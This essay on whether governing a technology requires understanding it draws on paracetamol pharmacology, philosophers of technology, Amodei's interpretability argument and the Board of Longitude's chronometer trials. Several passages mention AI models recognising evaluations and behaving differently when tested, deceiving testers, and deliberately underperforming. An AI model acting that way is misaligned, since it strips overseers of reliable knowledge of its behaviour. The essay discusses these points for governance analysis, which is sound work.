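# Must People Understand a Technology Before They Can Govern It?

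## What counts as understanding a technology, and what counts as governing it?

Governing a technology means setting limits on how people make or use it, checking that they keep to those limits, and being able to correct or stop what goes wrong. Governments do this for medicines, aircraft, power stations and many other technologies, and courts, insurers and professional bodies do parts of it too. They have often governed technologies that nobody could fully explain. Examples range from eighteenth-century navigation instruments to today's artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers cannot reliably predict what their systems will do.

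Writers on technology policy disagree about whether people must understand a technology before they can govern it, and much of the disagreement comes from the words. "Understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge, which different people can hold, and "governing" covers several jobs, which call for different kinds of knowledge. Understanding may also help people govern without being a precondition, or it may come afterwards, as when a law requires tests that produce knowledge nobody had when the legislature passed it.

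### Three kinds of knowledge

A person with a fever who takes two tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America) knows that the fever will probably come down and that the packet gives a daily maximum. The person doesn't know how the tablets work, and no one else fully knows either. *Paracetamol*, a review of the drug's history (Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues, 2026), calls its mechanism "incompletely defined". The drug went on sale in the United States in 1950 and has kept lowering fevers while researchers have revised their explanations. In the early 1970s, researchers proposed that it blocks the brain's production of prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and fever. In 2002, others proposed a particular enzyme as the target, but later studies mostly failed to confirm this in humans. In the current account, a breakdown product of the drug acts on several signalling systems at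 once.

The patient has knowledge of behaviour, which is knowing what a thing will do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone can say why. The pharmacologists want knowledge of mechanism, which is knowing how a thing works inside and why it does what it does. A third kind, knowledge of effects, is knowing what a thing's use does to people, society and the environment.

Each can exist without the others. An official who counts hospital admissions can learn that paracetamol overdose is a leading cause of acute liver failure without knowing what the drug does inside a liver, or how well it treats a headache. *Cancer Pain Is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, a 2025 review, explains that the liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product, which a substance called glutathione then neutralises. People understand how paracetamol harms better than how it helps. A biochemist may know the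 liver chemistry in detail, but cannot work out from it whether a tablet will ease a sore back, or how many people will take too many. The internet shows the same gap on a larger scale. Tripathi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, points out that people firmly understood how it worked but had no way of knowing what society would do with it.

What we know about how something behaves is always limited to certain conditions, which are easy to forget. Doctors had good evidence that paracetamol worked for fever and acute pain, and for decades they also recommended it for bad backs. When researchers finally tested it in a large randomised trial of patients with acute low back pain, it did no better than a placebo. They didn't need a new theory of how the drug works to find this out.

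Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, treats a made object as a meeting point between an inner environment, its substance and organisation, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it operates. If we know what a system is adapted to do and what surrounds it, we can often predict its behaviour while assuming very little about the inside. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how its prices will move after a new sales tax. Similarly, a device that counts to a thousand may be a notched wheel, a string of ten switches or a set of transistors, and a buyer who wants to know whether it counts correctly need not know which. Such predictions depend on having the goal right. If the firm is pursuing market share instead, the economist's prediction may fail, and earlier correct predictions may not have revealed the mistake.

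Seeing how a system works does not always help people predict what it will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 participants and a simple program that sorts sentences into positive and negative by adding up a score for each word. Everyone saw twenty of its verdicts. Some participants also saw how heavily each word had counted, which was a faithful explanation because the program does work that way. The explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted its verdicts on new sentences. When the experimenters added random noise, predictions got worse, but people felt no less able to predict. The participants were laypeople and the program was a toy system, and an engineer with the source code would surely do better. Still, the result is a reason not to mistake a feeling of understanding for knowledge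 of how a system will behave.

### Uncertainty that study removes, and unpredictability that stays

Schuff and colleagues borrow a distinction from uncertainty theory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something one could find out. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and more observations do not reduce it. For example, someone may know everything about how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll.

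Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) has an example of the removable sort. An experimenter draws a 40 cm pendulum 30 degrees to one side, lets it go and notes its position every quarter-second. One reading is 10 degrees and the next is 24 degrees on the other side. To check, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10 degrees, and a quarter-second later it is at 3 degrees. The pendulum looks erratic because the experimenter has left out a variable. Once the record includes speed as well as angle, each state leads to exactly one next state.

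Ashby notes that the colour of a roulette wheel's next throw is almost certainly not predictable, but the probability of red may well be, at about a half. We can still know how something behaves over the long run when its single events remain unpredictable, and for many purposes that is enough. A casino inspector can pass or fail a wheel without predicting any spin. This works because the result of any one spin is bearable. Where one bad outcome would be a catastrophe, a known frequency helps a government decide whether to allow the technology at all, but doesn't help it foresee that outcome.

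People may not know which sort of uncertainty they are facing, since Ashby's pendulum also looked random until someone measured its speed. This matters when they are deciding whether to act or wait, because waiting for more research helps only if the uncertainty can be removed.

### Who has to understand?

A patient who takes paracetamol relies on a pharmacist, who relies on a regulator, who relies on the people who ran the trials. Most users of most technologies depend on a similar chain and come to no harm by it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways the chain can fail. A system is opaque in practice when its users lack the skill to examine it, or when developers retrain it so often that reviews are out of date before they are finished. It is opaque in principle when no human, including the developer, is in a position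 to understand it. The paper classes virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets as opaque in both senses, at least in core aspects of how they work. A government can hire better experts to deal with opacity in practice, but no expert can tell it how a system works if that system is opaque in principle.

Rost (2026) says in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee. A regulator can lose that ability in more than one way. COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court forced disclosure. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are a harder case. Some show evaluation awareness, an ability to tell a test from ordinary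 use, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Rost holds that full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs would not solve this, though the comparison covers only six cases rated by one analyst, who offers its patterns as hypotheses. The word "opaque" hides the fact that a regulator whose tests the system can recognise is losing knowledge of how the system behaves, which the regulators of paracetamol could get from a trial.

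The public may also need to understand something, for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people accept power as rightful partly because they receive reasons they can follow and judge, and that a system's measured accuracy cannot replace those reasons. Abiri emphasizes a public framework that gives reasons ordinary people can understand, which does not require everyone to have knowledge of mechanism. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still follow "more people died with this drug than without it."

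### The tasks of governing

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes governing as setting rules, enforcing them, settling disputes about them and holding people to account. It adds that governing something does not mean controlling it absolutely. That seems right, since cars are governed by any ordinary standard even though they kill people every day.

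Governing a technology involves several tasks, which do not all require the same knowledge. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, list regulators' knowledge as one of six elements of a regulatory system, and note that auditing compliance requires different capacities from writing the rules or punishing breaches.

Choosing a limit mainly requires knowledge of a technology's effects, because someone has to decide which harm to prevent. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) includes a story that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried chiefly about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels. A speed limit would have been easy to write and enforce, but would have done little to prevent explosions. Doctors limit paracetamol to 4,000 mg a day, and the US Food and Drug Administration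 allows no more than 325 mg per dosage unit in prescription products that combine it with another drug. Setting these limits requires some knowledge of how harm rises with dose, but not an account of how the drug relieves pain.

Testing a technology against a limit requires some knowledge of how it behaves, and produces more. The tester can use a black-box test, judging the technology only by what it does. Knowledge of its mechanism may help earlier, when someone has to guess which conditions are worth testing.

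Black and Murray describe how governments have tended to choose between licensing, which requires permission before use, and liability, which makes someone pay after harm. Liability is usually enough where harm falls on individuals and money can compensate for it. Where the harm is a death, the maker needs a licence first. Where harm would spread through a whole system and nobody could repair it, governments restrict development as well as use, as they do with nuclear power. To apply this scheme, a government must know who would be hurt and whether the damage could be repaired. This knowledge of effects tends to be scarce when a technology is new.

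To decide liability, a court has to determine whether a particular product caused a particular injury. Of all the tasks in governing a technology, this one seems the most likely to require knowing how the product causes harm, although evidence about how often the injury occurs in a large population can sometimes be enough.

Inspection requires less understanding. An inspector can check a tablet against its label without knowing how pain works. Inspectors can also examine how people made and tested a product rather than the product itself. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes this point about AI by analogy with drug regulation. It argues that regulators did not require a full causal explanation of how drugs work, and that accountability came from procedures outsiders could audit.

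Verification means checking from outside that someone is keeping a rule or treaty, and it depends on signs that a violator cannot easily hide. Inspectors need to know what a forbidden activity uses up and leaves behind, which may take much less knowledge than understanding how the technology works.

Stopping a use of a technology requires the power to reach it and switch it off, and enough knowledge of its effects to recognize when to do so. It also requires some idea of what will happen next, since people may by then depend on it.

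### What "precondition" means

A precondition for something is a necessary condition, one without which it cannot happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet could have both and no people. Many things help without being necessary or sufficient, as a map helps a walker.

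People who argue about AI often confuse three claims: that knowing how a technology works is useful for governing it, that it is necessary, and that it is sufficient. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) surveys interpretability, research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, and lists ways it might help governments and companies. For instance, it could help testers draw out a model's dangerous abilities or check that a model is not deliberately underperforming. These are good reasons to want knowledge of mechanism, but they do not show that nobody can govern without it. It is also a mistake to conclude that such knowledge is unnecessary because a well-understood technology still does harm. Textbooks explain the chemistry of paracetamol poisoning and people still die of it, which shows only that knowledge of mechanism is not sufficient.

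The strong precondition claim is that no technology can be governed unless someone knows its mechanism. The weak precondition claim is that governing a technology requires some knowledge of it, if not of its mechanism then of its behaviour or effects. The title of O'Reilly (2023), *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, reads like the strong claim, but O'Reilly asks that AI companies disclose the measurements and control methods they already use, which is much closer to the weak claim. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* is about effects. It argues that because nobody knows what AI will be good for, governments cannot go beyond the general laws they already have.

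One well-governed technology of unknown mechanism would refute the strong claim, and medicines are the obvious candidates. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024), co-written by a scientist at the British medicines regulator, concludes that knowing a drug's mechanism is "desirable but unnecessary" for having an effective treatment. But an effective treatment is not necessarily well governed, and a defender of the strong claim has two replies to a case like paracetamol. The first is that somebody knew enough of the mechanism all along, which is hard to reconcile with the drug having been on sale for about twenty years before the prostaglandin proposal. The second, stronger reply is that paracetamol is a leading cause of liver failure and so is not an example of good governance. A convincing counterexample therefore needs limits that demonstrably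 worked at a time when nobody could explain the mechanism.

An example of governing without understanding must also involve a mechanism that nobody knew at the time, and some popular examples don't. Jang observes in *We can't regulate AI* that the US Congress didn't need to understand steam engines in 1887 to require that railroad fares be "reasonable and just". But engineers understood steam engines well by then, so the example shows only that legislators can do without knowledge of the mechanism. Congress also needed some idea of how unfair fares affected the people who paid them, so the example doesn't count against the weak claim.

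The weak claim, that governing a technology well requires some knowledge of how it behaves or what it does to people, is very nearly true by definition. A counterexample would be a technology that people governed well, and not by luck, without either kind of knowledge. The best candidate is probably a total ban, since a government can forbid something it knows nothing about, provided its inspectors can recognise it. But governing includes correcting mistakes, and a government that knew nothing about the technology's effects could never find out that its ban was a mistake. The weak claim is worth arguing about only when someone specifies how much knowledge a given task needs, who must have it, and whether they need it before the first use or only in time to correct a mistake.

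## Who has argued that understanding must come first, and why?

Several well-known writers have argued that people are in danger when their power to make things exceeds their understanding. Few of them defended the strong claim that understanding is a precondition for governing, because by "understanding" most meant something other than knowing how a technology works. Günther Anders, Hannah Arendt and Hans Jonas were philosophers who grew up in Germany, fled the Nazis and wrote with the atomic bomb in mind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that learn. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took up the theme in 2025. Of the five, only Amodei complains mainly that nobody knows how the technology works inside.

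### Effects too large to imagine

Anders called the problem the Promethean gap, after Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who gave people fire. His main account of it is in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), whose first volume appeared in English only in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists the four gaps Anders meant: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body. In each pair, the first has advanced rapidly while the second has barely changed.

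Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, illustrated the gap with numbers. We can at best repent the murder of one person, and we may be able to imagine ten, but destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can now cause effects far larger than they can imagine or feel.
2. Someone can take responsibility for an act only if they can imagine and feel what it does.
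3. So nobody can take responsibility for an act such as dropping a hydrogen bomb, and this includes the politicians and generals in charge.

Anders, in *Reflections on the H Bomb*, an excerpt from the 1956 book, says that we "know more and produce greater things than we can imagine or feel". This problem doesn't depend on a lack of technical knowledge, so a physicist who understood the bomb completely would be in the same position as everyone else.

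The first premise is hard to dispute, and Anders adds two reasons why the gap makes terrible acts easier. People normally hold back from such acts because they think about the consequences, and they can't do that when the consequences are too large to think about. The work is also divided among so many specialists that each can do an honest job without seeing the whole. Machines can take over even the final judgement. In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs retells a story Anders used about General Douglas MacArthur, in which a computer received the data on whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The computer could weigh only numbers, so the deaths were entered as profit and loss.

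The second premise is weaker. A road-safety official cannot mourn ten thousand deaths, but can tell from the figure that a rule is failing. Much of what governments do well depends on such figures. Anders, who had the Nazi extermination camps in mind as well as the bomb, would probably answer that replacing conscience with procedure was what alarmed him. He is right that a statistic doesn't restrain people as a victim's face does. But what they lack then is a motive, and more research into effects would not supply one. His argument is a good reason to doubt that knowing a technology's effects is enough to govern it, but it doesn't show that officials must be able to imagine a harm before they can limit it.

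Anders also drew a political conclusion. Because everyone is "equally incompetent" where the end of the world is at stake, no group of experts may claim the decision for itself, and everyone has the same right and duty to raise the alarm. Anders is too quick to infer equal ignorance from an equal failure of imagination. A general and a shopkeeper may be equally unable to picture a destroyed city, but one may know far more than the other about fallout. Their right to a say doesn't depend on equal knowledge. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects that treating the gap as common to all humanity hides differences of class and the role of capital. This matters for governing because holding people to account requires knowing who decided and who gained.

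Anders's remarks on bomb tests bear more directly on how governments learn. He argued that the tests were not experiments, because an experiment has to stay inside the laboratory, and fallout from the tests had already contaminated Japanese fishermen. Governments often learn about a technology's effects by trying it on a small scale, but they cannot do this safely if the trial itself does the harm. Anders overstated the point, since scientists learned a good deal about fallout from the tests. But other people were harmed in the process, and nobody could have learned about a full nuclear war in the same way.

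As a remedy, Anders proposed widening the moral imagination through repeated, deliberate effort. He admitted it might not work, because the capacity to feel may have fixed limits, but he thought people had to try anyway.

Jonas argued that modern technology makes knowledge a duty. *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025) reports that he later wrote to apologise for coming so close to the arguments of Anders, a friend since their student days in the 1920s. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) argues that most actions used to have effects close to the person acting, in both place and time. A decent person needed no science to judge them, and nobody was blamed for the remote results of a well-considered act. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, add up over generations and often cannot be undone. If people are responsible for those effects, they have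 a duty to know about them, and their knowledge must match the scale of what they can do.

Jonas then says that people cannot have this knowledge, because their ability to predict effects falls behind the technical knowledge that gives them the power to cause those effects. He concludes that recognising their ignorance is part of the duty to know, and that they must police their power all the same. So although he makes knowledge of effects "a prime duty", he does not make it a precondition for governing, and he treats ignorance as a reason to govern more strictly.

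It seems odd to have a duty to know what nobody can know. We blame a drug company for missing a side effect that a trial would have shown, but not one that no available method could have found. It makes more sense to have a duty to find out what one can and be careful about the rest. But we can't tell from ignorance alone which choice is careful, because refusing a technology can also have large and lasting effects. A government that had banned synthetic fertiliser for fear of harming rivers would have changed how many people the world could feed.

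Jonas therefore needs a further premise. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the later book in which he developed the argument, he gives bad forecasts priority over good ones. He joins this to a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine an outcome they fear in order to discover what is worth protecting. Someone could accept everything he says about the reach of technology and still reject the priority he gives to bad forecasts.

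### Words for what people do

The prologue to *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958) begins with the launch of the first satellite in 1957. Arendt had been married to Anders until 1937, and the website Aphelis prints passages from the two side by side. They sound alike, but Arendt was concerned with speech, while Anders was concerned with imagination and feeling. Anders's worry, but not Arendt's, applies to a person who can say in plain words that a bomb will kill a hundred thousand people and still feel almost nothing.

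Arendt's argument starts from physics. Scientists can state some of its truths in equations and confirm them by building things that work, but cannot put them into ordinary language without producing something close to nonsense. But politics takes place in speech, and people who live together can make sense of what they do only by talking about it. If the ability to do things separated permanently from the ability to think and talk about them, people could no longer decide together what to do. They would be at the mercy of "every gadget which is technically possible". She puts this conditionally and says nobody yet knows whether the separation is final.

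Arendt's premise is about knowing how a technology works, but her conclusion is about deciding how to use it, for which people mainly need to be able to describe its effects. People can say that a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and argue about whether anyone should drop another, without knowing quantum theory. Her premise supports her conclusion only when the effects also have to be described in technical terms. This happens to some extent. An argument about a safe dose of radiation soon turns into one about units and small probabilities, and although an expert can translate these into "one extra cancer in every thousand people", the public has to trust the translation. Abiri's demand for reasons that ordinary people can follow is a present-day version of this worry.

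Arendt makes another claim in the prologue that does not depend on her argument about equations. She says that whether to use new technical powers is a political question, which scientific methods cannot settle. She would not leave it to professional scientists or professional politicians. People with perfect knowledge of a technology's mechanism, behaviour and effects would still have to decide whether to use it.

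### Understanding that arrives in time

Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), granted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". He worried about how long that could take.

His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). It gave weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and it adjusted the weights by going back over earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. The programmers knew how the learning worked, since they had designed it, but they could not foresee the play. From this and similar cases Wiener reasoned as follows:

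1. Machines can act in ways their designers did not foresee, and faster than people can follow.
2. To prevent harm, people need a way to change the machine's course, and they also need information that tells them when to use it.
3. If they understand what the machine is doing only after it has finished, they have the first but lack the second.
4. So their understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

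Wiener compared the second step to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient can't stand. He also imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

The first three steps hold up well. The fourth doesn't quite follow, because people can also slow the machine down, restrict what it can reach, or set a limit beforehand. The factory owner could have told the machine to stop at a certain number of unsold bottles. He would need to know that unsold bottles cost money, but he wouldn't need to follow the machine's reasoning. Wiener's premises support a form of the weak precondition claim: somebody must know enough about how the machine behaves, early enough, to step in or to set a limit in advance.

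A machine that finds strategies its designers did not foresee may do harm that nobody thought to set a limit against. Wiener therefore wanted designers to understand the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. This is knowledge of mechanism, but he wanted it in order to foresee behaviour. Where people cannot interrupt a machine, he said, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For example, a machine trained on war games might learn to win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. To avoid that, its makers would have to know how the game's scoring differs from what they care about, which they could not learn by studying the machine.

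Amodei made a similar argument about timing in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, but focused on the mechanisms inside models. Developers choose a model's general design, training data and training method, but they don't directly design its internal workings, which emerge during training. As a result, nobody can explain precisely why its summary of a financial document uses particular words. Amodei argued that developers therefore cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He expected AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027, and a reliable way to examine their internal workings within five to ten years. He concluded that researchers were in a race to make interpretability work before such systems arrived.

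Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Taken literally, that is too strong, because paracetamol is an earlier example, and so are wheat and dogs, which people bred for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Amodei himself compares training a model to growing a plant, and in a footnote he lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the things people understand in principle but not in detail.

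A narrower claim is easier to defend. I know of no earlier technology whose makers could inspect all of it and understand so little of what they saw. The makers of an AI model can read every number in it, yet people cannot explain the model itself. The chemists who made paracetamol could not explain its effect on the body, but they knew the structure of the molecule.

VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* interviewed Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, for its discussion of the essay. Kapoor treats AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. That comparison is mostly about how a technology spreads and affects society, so it can be right even if AI is unusual in how little its makers can explain.

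Amodei's argument about testing matters more for governing AI than the claim of novelty. Medicines regulators can rely on trials, but Amodei argues that testing fails when it is used to detect deceit. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but isn't reliable. If he is right, people need to understand how an AI system works to tell whether it is deceptive, because tests are unreliable for that purpose. The argument does not extend to every harm an AI system might do, since a test can show whether a model gives wrong medical advice, provided the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

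Amodei does not think that governing has to wait, either. He opposed requiring companies to examine their models' insides, at least at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. He supported making companies disclose their safety practices. He also supported export controls on chips, which he hoped would give interpretability a year or two to catch up. He has a commercial interest in the matter, since Anthropic sells AI models and, as he says openly, hopes to gain an advantage over competitors from interpretability. He also assumes that nobody can stop the progress of AI. Someone who accepted his other premises but thought governments could stop it might conclude that they should hold back the most powerful systems until researchers can explain them.

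### Steam engines before thermodynamics

The standard reply to these arguments is that practice often comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat, and around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics. For more than a century, people built, sold and improved steam engines without the science that explains their limits. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for this habit of relying on what works and leaving the explanation for later.

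Newcomen understood more about his engine than the example suggests. He could explain what each part did: steam filled the cylinder, cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down. He lacked a general theory of heat. The example is also about making a technology, and people can make something successfully while governing it badly.

Still, the reply counts against at least the broad form of Amodei's claim of novelty. It doesn't affect his point about deceit, because a steam engine can't behave better when someone inspects it.

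The steam engine governor counts against part of Wiener's argument. In 1788 James Watt fitted his engines with a pair of spinning balls that rose as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve. This governor corrected the speed faster than an attendant could, eighty years before James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical theory of such devices. But Watt knew which quantity to control, and engineers had decades to learn from their failures, whereas Wiener was worried about machines for which people have neither advantage.

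The reply barely applies to Anders or Arendt. In their main example, the atomic bomb, the physics of nuclear fission came before the weapon, and neither of them thought that having the theory was enough.

Jonas could use the steam engine as evidence for his view, because its builders could not have known what burning coal on a large scale would do to the climate. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius published the first calculation of how much a change in carbon dioxide would warm or cool the planet. This was more than 180 years after Newcomen's engine and some decades after thermodynamics had explained how steam engines worked.

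## Did the judges of navigation instruments need to know how they worked?

People may be able to judge a machine without knowing enough to build one, if they have a fair test and a way to read the result. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude (its position east or west) and appointed commissioners, later called the Board of Longitude, to decide who had earned the money. Half a century later, the commissioners agreed that a watch by John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, had met Parliament's limit on error. But they refused to pay him in full until he had explained how it worked and other people had made more like it.

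### Four minutes to a degree

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, or one degree every four minutes. A navigator can find the local time from the height of the Sun, and a clock set before departure still shows the time at home. If it is noon on the ship when the clock reads four in the afternoon, the ship is four hours, or 60 degrees, west of home. If the clock is wrong by four minutes, the navigator's longitude is wrong by one degree, which is 60 nautical miles at the equator.

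Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree of longitude, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, according to the transcription in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*. Half a degree is two minutes of clock time, which allows an error of just under three seconds a day over a six-week passage to the West Indies. The best pocket watches of the time were accurate only to within about a minute a day, according to Betts in *John Harrison (1693–1776) and Lt. Cdr Rupert T. Gould R.N. (1890–1948)*.

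Parliament left the method open. The Act's preamble, printed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, describes the known methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". Isaac Newton had told a parliamentary committee that a watch was one possible method. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* reports his caveat that nobody had yet made one that could cope with a ship's motion and with changes in heat, moisture and gravity. So the legislators fixed the permitted error without knowing what sort of device would meet it, and made a voyage to the West Indies the final test. They also wanted the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", as the Act is quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Acts of Parliament and awards*. Much of the later quarrel was about what that phrase required.

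### Jamaica and Barbados

Harrison had built three large sea clocks by 1759, when he finished the watch now known as H4. His son William took it to Jamaica in the winter of 1761–62. Ocean Navigator shows that the figure histories often give for its error on arrival, only 5.1 seconds slow, depends on a correction made after the voyage.

A navigator can find longitude with a watch that loses three seconds every day, provided that it always loses three, because he can add them back. This steady daily gain or loss is the watch's rate. At Portsmouth, H4 had lost 24 seconds in nine days, or about 2.66 seconds a day. At Jamaica it was more than three minutes out, which was too much for the full reward. At 2.66 seconds a day, it would have lost about 215 seconds over the 81 days that had passed, and allowing for that loss leaves an error of 5.1 seconds. But the Harrisons had not declared this rate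 before sailing, and a supporter published it only afterwards. Jamaica's longitude was also uncertain, though by modern measurements that changes the result by only nine seconds.

The missing rate was the serious fault, because someone who can choose the correction after seeing the answer can make a bad watch look good. A Board minute in Cambridge Digital Library records that the commissioners found the experiments insufficient, ordered a second voyage and granted Harrison £2,500 for a useful invention. The commissioners didn't need to know what was inside the watch to see what was wrong with the test. Harrison also had a fair complaint. He said the Board refused to show him its calculations for three years.

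For the second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, Harrison set out his corrections beforehand. The Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to work out the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found* gives H4's error as 39.2 seconds, about a third of the two minutes allowed and equivalent to less than ten miles in a ship's position. hpdst.gr's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* (1966) gives the error in Maskelyne's own longitude for the island as 8.77 miles. Even added together, the two errors would have been under 19 miles, within the limit of 30.

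### Why the Board withheld the money

The commissioners accepted the result in February 1765. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* sets out the terms they then proposed. Harrison would receive £7,500 once he had explained the principles of the watch and handed over his timekeepers for public use, and another £10,000 once other timekeepers had been made and had proved accurate to half a degree. With the £2,500 already granted, this came to the full £20,000. Parliament put the scheme into law that May.

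Lord Barrington, Treasurer of the Navy and a commissioner, defended the Board in the House of Commons. His notes, described in Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, show that the Board did not doubt the trial but wanted to understand the watch better and to know whether anyone could make another.

Some people also argued that H4 might have succeeded by luck. A rough calculation suggests that this was possible but unlikely. Suppose an ordinary good watch gains or loses up to a minute a day, with every rate equally likely. After six weeks it could be up to 42 minutes fast or slow, and it would be within two minutes of the correct time on about one voyage in 21. The worry about copies was more serious. A watchmaker had to make every part again by hand, so one watch's performance on a voyage was very weak evidence of how the next would perform. Engineers can copy software exactly,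 including the computed logic that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

### What the explanation added

Harrison took H4 apart at his house in London between 14 and 22 August 1765. Maskelyne attended with three watchmakers, two clergymen and an instrument maker, according to *The Principles of Mr. Harrison's Time-keeper*, which the Board later published (transcribed in Stanley, 2024). Harrison explained that in a common watch the driving wheels have about a third as much power over the balance (the swinging wheel that sets the pace) as the balance's own spring. In H4 they had about an eightieth, so unevenness in the wheels mattered much less. The watch rewound a small spring near the balance every seven and a half seconds, which kept the force on the balance nearly constant. A strip of brass and steel bent with the temperature and adjusted the balance-spring to match. Harrison concluded that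 such a watch "goes entirely from Principle, and not from Chance".

This was a good answer to the suspicion of luck. Knowing why a watch resists heat and motion gives us a reason to expect the next one to resist them too, which two successful voyages can't give us. But the explanation had gaps. Harrison tuned the temperature strip by trial, placing the watch near a fire and altering the strip until the watch ran as it did in the cold. Stanley, citing Betts, says that nobody yet knows how Harrison shaped the tiny diamond pallets through which the wheels push the balance. Maskelyne's notes show that after the Jamaica voyage Harrison added a pin that evened out the swings of the balance. The commissioners had therefore tested two slightly different mechanisms, which they could hardly have learned from the outside.

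The Board then had Maskelyne test H4 at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich for ten months from May 1766. The watch gained nearly 20 seconds a day at first, and Maskelyne concluded that nobody could rely on it to keep longitude to half a degree for more than a fortnight. Harrison replied angrily in 1767 in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*. He said he had changed the watch's rate himself for an experiment after the disclosure, and had told several people so. Yet Maskelyne had compared its first six weeks with true time without allowing for the rate. A gain of 20 seconds a day adds up to 14 minutes in six weeks, which would put a ship three and a half degrees out even if the watch were perfectly steady.

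Harrison was right about those six weeks, but his own recalculation was no better than the one his supporters had used for Jamaica. He showed that the watch had kept close to its average gain over the period he was judging, or over the whole trial, but a captain leaving port couldn't know that average in advance. For the later periods, Maskelyne had compared each six weeks with the six before, which is closer to what a captain could do.

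The pamphlet's objections to the test conditions are stronger. Maskelyne kept the watch in a glazed box at a sunny window and the thermometer in the shade, so nobody knew how hot the watch became. He also tested it in frost and in upright positions, although Harrison had told him that this watch would not run evenly in either and would never face them on a ship. A judge who knew the mechanism could predict which conditions would make the watch fail, but still had to decide whether those failures mattered at sea.

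Harrison distrusted the judge as well as the test. Maskelyne favoured a rival method based on the Moon's position, and Harrison accused him of having money at stake in it. The watch's box had two locks, and a retired officer from Greenwich Hospital held the second key, but Harrison said one lock could be picked with a bent nail and some of the officers could barely climb the hill. Cambridge Digital Library's *Trials of Harrison's chronometers* describes a signed certificate for every day of the trial. The certificates are evidence against tampering with the watch, but they don't address the further complaint that Maskelyne alone controlled the clock he compared it with.

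### Kendall's copy

The Board paid Larcum Kendall, one of the watchmakers at the disclosure, to copy H4. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *K1*, he agreed to do it "part for part" but had little faith in the design and would not guarantee that it would work. He finished the copy, known as K1, in 1769. By copying the parts, he had reproduced H4's performance despite his doubts about the design. James Cook took K1 on his second great voyage in 1772 and came to call it his "never failing guide".

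K1 cost £450, plus £50 for adjusting it, so the Board asked Kendall for something simpler. His £200 version, K2, left out the small spring that was rewound every few seconds, and it never performed well. A third version, at £100, was no better. Kendall had heard Harrison's full explanation but still removed an essential part. Copying a device takes much less understanding than changing it, and a regulator who approves one version because it passed a test has to be careful about the next one.

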